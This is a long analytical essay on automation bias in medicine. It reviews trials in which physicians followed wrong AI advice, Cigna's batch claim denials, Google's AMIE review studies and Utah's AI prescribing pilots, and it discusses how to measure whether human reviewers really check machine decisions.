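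This conclusion wrongly assumes that she makes no mistakes when she works alone. In the pilot study *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainee surgeons with five to six years of postgraduate experience identified the gallbladder's surface with only 62% accuracy without AI help. Trainees with the AI overlay identified it more precisely and chose safer points to begin cutting. An overlay could therefore be worth having even if surgeons seldom catch its errors, provided that it errs less often than they do. There is no controlled evidence yet that such tools reduce bile duct injuries, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*.

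The trainees' results also make the 60.6% harder to interpret. A surgeon who accepts a wrong line may be deferring to the software, or she may have been about to draw the same line herself, and only the first is automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) separates the two in an experiment where 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI support. In 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a judgement that had been correct. That is far below 60.6%, but the two figures measure different things, and the 7% excludes every error that the expert and the software would both have made.

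### From still frames to a live operation

Surgeons may do worse in a real operation. A product that was wrong three times in ten would probably never reach an operating theatre. Errors there should be much rarer, which makes complacency more likely. The surgeon also has to attend to bleeding, instruments and colleagues, perhaps with little time. In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make it more severe.

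Other differences favour the surgeon. A still frame shows one view, but in the theatre she can move the camera, pull on the tissue to see how it is attached, and recall the patient's scans. She can also cut a few millimetres and stop if something looks wrong. This extra information should raise *d′*, perhaps by a lot. *The robotic PIANO* notes, however, that many robotic consoles provide rich vision but little direct force feedback, so surgeons have to judge tension from how the tissue deforms.

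She may also be able to remove the overlay to see the anatomy without it. In a trial of live gallbladder surgery described on Syfrah, software marks safe areas in green and unsafe ones in red, and surgeons can have it turned off at any time.

The higher stakes of a real operation could matter too. In *Feeling the Stakes* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), realistic surroundings changed how participants responded when they judged technology for image-guided surgery. Such studies usually take place in office-like rooms, so the error rates they report may not apply in an operating theatre.

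Judgments also vary with experience. *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality* (2025), a study of anatomical overlays in robot-assisted surgery, found that novices tended to rate the overlays more leniently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in diagnostic trials with mammograms, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not remove it.

### What patients expect of the surgeon

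Patients count on the surgeon to catch such errors. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. They wanted the surgeon to oversee decisions, adapt to changes and intervene if necessary.

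Of those asked, 56% were highly willing to have surgery with a semi-autonomous robot, but only 14% were if the robot would control decisions that could leave them disabled. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over every part of the process, although about a third also wanted the robot to have a high level of control over taking their preferences into account. Some feared that surgeons would come to rely on the robot and lose the skill to finish an operation without it.

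The interviews can't show how common these views are, since fewer than one in ten of the patients the researchers approached took part. The robots were also hypothetical. Still, a patient under anaesthetic might understandably want a person in the room who can say no.

A hospital can have a surgeon present, as patients want, without providing the protection they expect from it. Every surgeon in Morais and colleagues' experiment was present, qualified and free to reject the AI's incision line, yet together they accepted most of the wrong lines. When the interviewers asked which of 18 kinds of information patients would need before consenting, 74% chose how the surgeon would fix a robot failure. The list did not include how often surgeons notice the robot's mistakes, which patients who rely on the surgeon's oversight would have good reason to ask about.

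### Uncertainty, previews and boundaries

Cho and colleagues' 2026 review discusses several ways to make checking easier, including showing the surgeon how uncertain the software is. For example, Geshvadi and colleagues developed displays of how confidence in the registration varies across the surgical field, and studied them in virtual brain tumour removals. A surgeon could then see that the map is reliable near the skull but doubtful beside the tumour.

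Such a display raises *d′* only if the software tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. If the display flags good and bad alignments equally often, it will make the surgeon stricter but no better at telling them apart. It also gives no warning when the software is confident but wrong, a weakness shared by robots that call for help when they are uncertain. The explanations in the Johns Hopkins experiment already indicated whether the network was certain, and participants still missed many of its errors.

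*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. A coarse warning such as "check this edge" might be safer. Better still, the software could show no line when its prediction is uncertain, so that the surgeon has to judge for herself without a wrong line influencing her.

Software can also preview the planned movement on a virtual copy of the robot and the patient before the robot moves. This should help the surgeon catch a mistake in the plan, such as a drill path towards the wrong side of a vertebra. It is much less useful for catching a registration error, because a preview that relies on the same faulty map will show the drill entering the right spot while the real drill is 3 mm away.

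The robot's controller enforces virtual boundaries that keep the tool out of forbidden zones, such as the area around the spinal cord, whoever is steering. These boundaries protect against a slip of the hand or a bad incision line even if the surgeon doesn't notice it. But the controller uses the registration to locate each zone. If the registration is off by 3 mm, so is the boundary, and the robot may stop the surgeon from entering a safe area while letting the tool into a dangerous one.

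A check on the registration therefore needs information that the registration did not use. The surgeon could touch a bony landmark with a tracked pointer and see whether the screen shows the tip on that landmark. She could also take another X-ray from a different angle, which would reveal a depth error that the first image hid. Either check would give her better evidence than looking longer at the original overlay. *When can multi-fragment 2D/3D registration be trusted?* (2026) pursues a version of the second check for pelvic fractures, using uncertainty to plan the next view.

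Keeping the surgeon's hands involved may also help. Chen and colleagues' system for drilling screw holes in the spine, described in Cho and colleagues' review, combines a visual overlay, force feedback and a model of where the surgeon is looking. It outperformed both full human control and full robot control. A surgeon with a hand on the drill can feel it meet unexpectedly soft bone, which an approval screen would not show.

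Tracking where the checker looks might also help identify unreliable checks. Cho, Taylor and Unberath (2024), in *Misjudging the Machine*, recorded people's gaze while they judged registrations and found that gaze measures have potential for predicting how well the person and the machine perform together. The measures need more work for each task, but a system might eventually ask for a second check when someone approves an alignment after barely looking at the bone.

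A hospital can test any of these remedies with seeded errors. If surgeons reject more wrong proposals but also many more right ones, the new display may have made them more cautious without improving their ability to tell the two apart (*d′*).

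## Physicians given wrong advice in randomised trials

A surgeon who accepts a wrong incision line from software might have drawn the same line without it. Randomised trials address this by giving comparable groups of physicians different advice about the same patients, so a large difference between the groups' answers very probably comes from the advice. The trials so far have tested software advice on written cases, sometimes with X-rays or scans attached, and none has involved a robot.

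### Three wrong answers out of six

Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for a trial published in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions (vignettes). They could use conventional sources and, if they wished, ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

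Three assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those exposed to errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The exposed group also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

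These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations given to the exposed group were right. If the errors affected only the vignettes that contained them, they lowered scores on those vignettes by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the other participants, they lowered scores on those vignettes by about 40 points among participants who consulted it.

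The comparison group received correct advice, which probably raised its scores, so the 14-point gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. Measuring the harm alone requires a comparison with physicians who get no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in a study of 259 US clinicians. When software gave wrong predictions about why a patient was short of breath, 50% of treatment decisions were right, compared with 62% when clinicians decided without software.

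### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have objected that wrong information from any source would have this effect. If so, Qazi and colleagues showed that physicians are susceptible to bad advice, which is a much older problem than AI. Their trial can't test this objection, because all the advice came from ChatGPT.

A third group could receive the same recommendations, with the same errors and wording, but believe that an experienced colleague had written them. If the physicians who thought the advice came from ChatGPT did worse than this group on the wrong recommendations, the difference would be an effect of automation. A fourth group with no advice would show whether the wrong recommendations made physicians' decisions worse or only deprived them of the help that correct advice gives.

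In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy, and the stated source made no significant difference. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice.

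The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they didn't rely on it any less. If a hospital surveys its staff and finds them sceptical of AI, that is therefore only weak evidence that they will rely on its advice less.

So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to be largely right about the cause. Whether Qazi and colleagues measured automation bias then depends mostly on how the term is defined. Their registered plan, *Trust or Verify?*, describes it as "the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions", which doesn't require people to trust machines more than colleagues. The objection matters more for remedies, because if physicians follow wrong advice because it is advice, warning them about AI in particular may do little. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically ask a colleague after they have looked at the case themselves, while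 software can show them an answer before they start. Physicians can also question a colleague.

### Outcomes that contradicted the machine

Physicians might still learn to distrust a bad system once they see how its patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each one, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second.

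| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
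| Correct judgement for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have thought the AI was right. To see that it was wrong, a physician had to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group. There were only about 27 in one group and 17 in the other, so chance alone could easily have produced a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points.

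The belief in a useless drug is harder to excuse, because on average a physician treated about 35 of the 60 patients and left 25 untreated, and both groups recovered equally often. The judgements for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. My guess is that many physicians looked only at the patients they had treated, though the experiments did not test this.

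Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI's labels may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how anyone had tested the AI. In practice, physicians have good reason to follow an established classification until they have strong evidence against it. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human source. The team had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without explicitly describing the classification as AI-based, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the labels coming from an AI. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable also did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

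A hospital won't necessarily learn from experience that a machine is faulty when the machine's advice determines who gets treated. Somebody has to deliberately compare outcomes, including those of patients whose clinicians did not follow the advice.

### Training and nudges

All 44 physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a 20-hour training course, which did not fully protect them from the wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because that would require giving the same advice to physicians who had not taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also enrolled only physicians who had completed training.

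Knowing the medical task may protect people from wrong advice better than a course on AI does. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that experts were less susceptible to such advice, as were the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study. Practice with AI tools might also help, but the evidence comes from exploratory comparisons that could reflect other differences between clinicians.

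*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of a different remedy. The trial gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were seriously wrong. Half the physicians also got a nudge, which consisted of a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a confidence signal for each case. The signal was a number and a traffic light based on the average rating from three LLMs of different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those without it, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

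That is encouraging, but a nudge that makes physicians distrust everything would also raise scores when half the advice is wrong. The trial's registry entry asks specifically whether the nudge reduces acceptance of incorrect recommendations, while the abstract gives one average for right and wrong advice together. Several different effects would produce that average:

| Change with right advice | Change with wrong advice | Average |
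| --- | --- | --- |
| +5 | +10.2 | +7.6 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 |
| −5 | +20.2 | +7.6 |

In the last row, the nudge raises the average score only if more than about one in five recommendations is wrong. With a model that erred in 5% of cases, it would lower the score by nearly 4 points. In the first row, the nudge would raise the score at any error rate. That result is quite possible, because a green light could persuade a physician to accept good advice she would otherwise have ignored. Before buying such a system, a hospital should ask for the nudge's effect when recommendations are right and, separately, when they are wrong.

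The seeded errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be with real ones. The researchers put the mistakes into ChatGPT's answers deliberately, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a real model errs because a case is misleading, other models may well make the same error, and the light would then show green. A physician who follows the light is also still relying on machines, and on more of them than before.

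### Explanations that persuade

Showing the machine's reasoning should, in principle, let a physician find the faulty step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

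Step-by-step reasoning raised physicians' accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working without AI. The other two formats raised it by 5.0 and 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The researchers' own figures give that conclusion little support. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists' answers matched the wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. GPT-4 was also right more often in the step-by-step format, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. This may account for part of the gain, although an advantage remained after the researchers controlled for it.

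Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses. Their answers matched its top diagnosis in 80% of cases where that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. This is surprising, because physicians use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early. Perhaps a list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives. Some of the radiologists would have made the same mistakes without the advice, but the difference between formats is large.

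AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that, in an earlier trial by Jabbour's group, clinicians given systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people using a dermatology tool that gave plain-language explanations. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool whether it was right or wrong. This effect weakened sharply with clinical training but did not disappear.

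### Judging before seeing the answer

If the problem is that advice arrives before physicians have thought about the case, they could answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In one group, the AI gave its opinion before the physician did. In the other, the physician answered first using conventional resources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise. The AI could also set out where its opinion and the physician's agreed and disagreed.

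Physicians scored 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. The second group's initial answers, given without the AI, averaged 75%. The 3-point difference between the groups was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so a real difference of 3 points could easily have gone undetected. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians did 8.9% better with the AI first.

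This is weaker evidence against judging first than it looks, because Everett and colleagues put no deliberate errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone averaged 87%. When advice is that good, anything that makes physicians follow it more closely will raise their scores, though it would presumably hurt them when the advice was wrong. Even in this trial, scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after physicians saw the second opinion, and rose in 36%.

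The trial also revealed an unexpected problem with consulting the AI after the physician had answered. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but it could already see that answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a physician's answer. An AI that copies the physician's diagnoses can't correct her mistakes, so the system should produce and store its answer before it receives hers, and show it only afterwards.

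To test whether judging before seeing advice protects against errors, an experiment has to vary both the order and the quality of the advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, did so with trainee teachers in China, who chose a response to a classroom problem and a reason for it. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct answer compared with those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, they had 0.82 times the odds. This reduction was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.13, so a considerable reduction can't be ruled out. The participants also weren't physicians, though nothing obvious suggests that the effect is limited to classrooms.

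Clinicians who judge a case before seeing advice can still be misled by it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified images alone and then again with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice. At those rates, the advice improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about three in ten recommendations are wrong.

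### When the machine says nothing

A robot that hands over a decision may give no advice at all, and Jabbour and colleagues come closest to testing that. Their clinicians decided whether patients with acute respiratory failure needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in any combination. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the software's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you", but still showed its predictions for the patient's other conditions.

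| For the predictions the software would withhold | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician sees the prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Software defers to the clinician | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians had to confirm that the software "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue, but many may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, the rate of missed treatments rose 13 percentage points from baseline, compared with 2 points among those who had. The unassisted cases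 always came first, so fatigue might have contributed, although it would not obviously explain why only missed treatments increased.

A surgical robot could cause the same mistake. Suppose it labels the artery and the bile duct on the surgeon's screen, leaves a third structure unlabelled and calls her. She may give that structure less attention than she would have on a screen with no labels. The robot should mark the structure as unidentified and say that it might be important.

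The result also affects the rule that compares the robot's chance of success, *p*, with the clinician's, *q*. Designers should measure *q* in clinicians who are answering calls, because they may do worse than clinicians working without the machine. If a wrong action is twenty times as bad as a call, a robot with a 53% chance of success should call a clinician whose chance is 62%, but not one whose chance is 55%. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, so this example only illustrates the problem.

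### From written cases to a robot's call

Written cases leave out much of what makes a robot's decisions difficult for a clinician. Physicians in the first Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient, with the relevant facts already collected on the page. A surgeon may have seconds and has to find the facts herself, though she also has more reason to be careful with a real patient than with an online survey. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving physicians spoken AI support during simulated consultations, and also found signs of over-reliance.

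The exact percentages therefore won't apply when a robot calls a clinician, but a wrong proposal will probably still sway her. If the robot can wait safely for a minute or two, it could show her the situation first, record what she would do, and only then reveal its own proposal. A nurse answering a call about a refused tablet nearly always has time for this. A surgeon facing a bleeding vessel doesn't, so the designers have to decide in advance whether the robot's proposals in such cases are right often enough to be worth showing her.

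## Physicians who sign off many machine decisions

Someone who approves a machine's decisions all day has much less time per case than the physicians in the randomised trials, and the employer often bought the machine to save that time. The best-documented examples come from an American health insurer, a Google study of AI consultations and two prescribing pilots in Utah. None involves a robot, but a nurse who answers calls from several hundred medicine dispensers would do similar work.

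### Three hundred thousand denials

American health insurers may refuse to pay for care that was not medically necessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing denials in batches. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") uses a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for particular illnesses. Software flags claims in which the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors then sign the denials. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

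Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes per claim. One director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

The savings depended on this speed. An ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and a doctor look at it, so Cigna had simply paid many cheap claims. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review of each claim would therefore have cost more than it saved.

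One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna told the reporters that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screening and that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. It called the claim that its doctors deny requests without examining them "incorrect". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit over PxDx, the company says that directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing, and that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. In its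 formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a language model, but a doctor can approve the output of either without checking it.

Cigna's best argument is that experts had already done the medical thinking when they wrote the coverage policies. If a claim lacks a required diagnosis code, a doctor may have little left to judge. But checking a claim against a list of codes leaves out why van Terheyden's doctor suspected a deficiency. A reviewer who opened the file might have found the reason, and catching such exceptions is much of the purpose of a doctor's review.

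### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because directors approved the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects that argument, finding that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

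The patients also rely on a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision themselves. The law specifies who must decide, but not how long they must spend or what they must read. California amended it in 2024, after the patients filed their current complaint, to stop AI tools from denying care on these grounds by themselves.

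At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. A denial can be correct under the plan even if nobody properly reviewed it, so evidence that doctors signed denials without proper review would not prove that Cigna owed the money.

Three of the six original plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. A fourth left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the stipulation, the two sides propose to finish their written arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action in March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

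### How to measure rubber-stamping

An obvious measure is how often reviewers overrule the machine, but a low override rate is also what a careful reviewer would produce if the machine were nearly always right. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good decisions that she wrongly overturns. Then

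override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different reviewers can have the same override rate:

| Reviewer and machine | Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Good decisions overturned | Override rate | Errors left in 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful reviewer, good machine | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor machine | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 180 |
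| Reviewer who overrules at random, poor machine | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 196 |

Time per case is more informative, at least when it is very short. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a doctor can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, which is too few to take in a diagnosis and a coverage policy. A long time is weaker evidence, because a doctor can leave a file open while she answers the phone. A very short average can also include a few proper reviews. A doctor who spent 100 seconds on one claim in every hundred and 0.2 seconds on each of the others would also average 1.2 seconds, so an auditor should look at the whole distribution of times.

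Seeded errors measure *c* directly, and a few are enough to detect a reviewer who checks nothing. A doctor who normally catches half of them would miss five out of five only about 3% of the time. The auditor also has to count how many good decisions she overturns. The seeded errors should resemble real mistakes, and somebody has to remove them before a patient receives a letter or a drug.

Reversals on appeal have the advantage of involving real errors. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of 300,000 denials unchallenged. Patients who appeal may have stronger cases than the rest, or just more persistence and medical knowledge, as van Terheyden had. They may also submit new information, and Cigna says its directors would reverse a denial if that information established medical necessity. A reversal may therefore mean that the first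 doctor needed more information before deciding, rather than that she misjudged what she had.

It would be better for outside doctors to review a random sample of all denials, whether or not the patient appealed, without seeing the original decision. A home-care service whose nurses release medicine doses remotely could similarly record how long each nurse looked at the call and whether she switched on the camera, and occasionally plant a test call in which she ought to withhold the dose.

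### Reviewing an AI's consultations

Google has tested a much slower kind of sign-off with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model system that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that may not give patients individual medical advice. It takes the patient's history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to narrow the list. A separate component checks each reply and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation.

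The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. Every consultation is handed to a physician, who reviews both documents beside the full transcript whenever she has time. She can edit them and send the message, or ask for a follow-up consultation instead.

Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios, going through each one three times, once with the AI and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians. The other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, professionals who often work under a physician's supervision. Like the AI, both groups had to withhold advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them. Independent physicians rated the results.

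| | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

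Reviewers accepted the same share of messages from the AI as from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, even though the AI's leading diagnosis was right far more often. This is good evidence that acceptance rates can be a poor measure of the quality of what reviewers accept.

These physicians reviewed the AI's messages rather than simply approving them. They saw a possible clinical reason to edit the message in 45% of scenarios, and Vedadi and colleagues report that they consistently corrected details the AI had made up. But their edits improved the AI's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The independent raters also thought the physicians had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. A hospital that measured only the physicians' effort would have concluded that this oversight was working well.

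Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations. Good drafts leave less room for improvement, the reviewers had no special training, and they may have edited with different aims from the raters'. Some edits added safety advice, which a score for diagnosis would not capture. These explanations are plausible. The study means that a hospital can't assume a physician's edits make a good draft safer, but it doesn't show that physicians should stop reviewing such drafts.

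Reviewing the AI's work took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, not from a randomised group in this one. If the figure holds, a physician could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. To handle ten times as many, she would have to review each case in a sixth of the time these physicians took, and she might well approve drafts without examining them. Reviewers already found the work demanding, partly because the AI wrote long notes.

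The results may not carry over to ordinary practice. The patients were actors working from scripts, and the consultations were in text, which leaves out things a physician would see or hear. The researchers deliberately chose fairly difficult conditions, each with a known answer. The workflow also suited software better than clinicians, who are used to giving advice as they go, so the comparison probably underestimates clinicians. Each reviewer handled only about nine consultations on average, too few to show what happens after months of mostly good drafts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

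*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) has since tested AMIE with 100 real patients, adults who chatted with it before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version could suggest possible diagnoses directly to patients. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if she saw a risk of harm, severe distress or a request to end the session, but no physician had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, though the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE did.

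That is encouraging, but the clinic excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. The supervising physicians also corrected errors with patients after the chat, so errors occurred even though no chat was stopped. Because one physician watched each conversation, the arrangement couldn't save much physician time.

### Prescribing in Utah

Utah's pilots start with close supervision and reduce it in stages. Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments for the skin. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review:

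- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, a physician reviews prescriptions before patients use them. In the second, the physician may find a mistake after a patient has started using the cream. In the third, no physician sees most of the prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months and states that this is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under laws that the agreement leaves in place.

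An earlier pilot, by the company Doctronic, covers only prescription renewals, but the drugs are more serious. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* lists 192 of them, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and passes problems to a clinician. It can't renew controlled drugs or change a treatment.

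Accounts of the review stages differ. Stanford Health Policy describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, says a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. The difference matters because, if the 250 patients had one renewal each, physicians would see an average of only 1.3 renewals per drug, far too few to reveal a problem with any particular drug.

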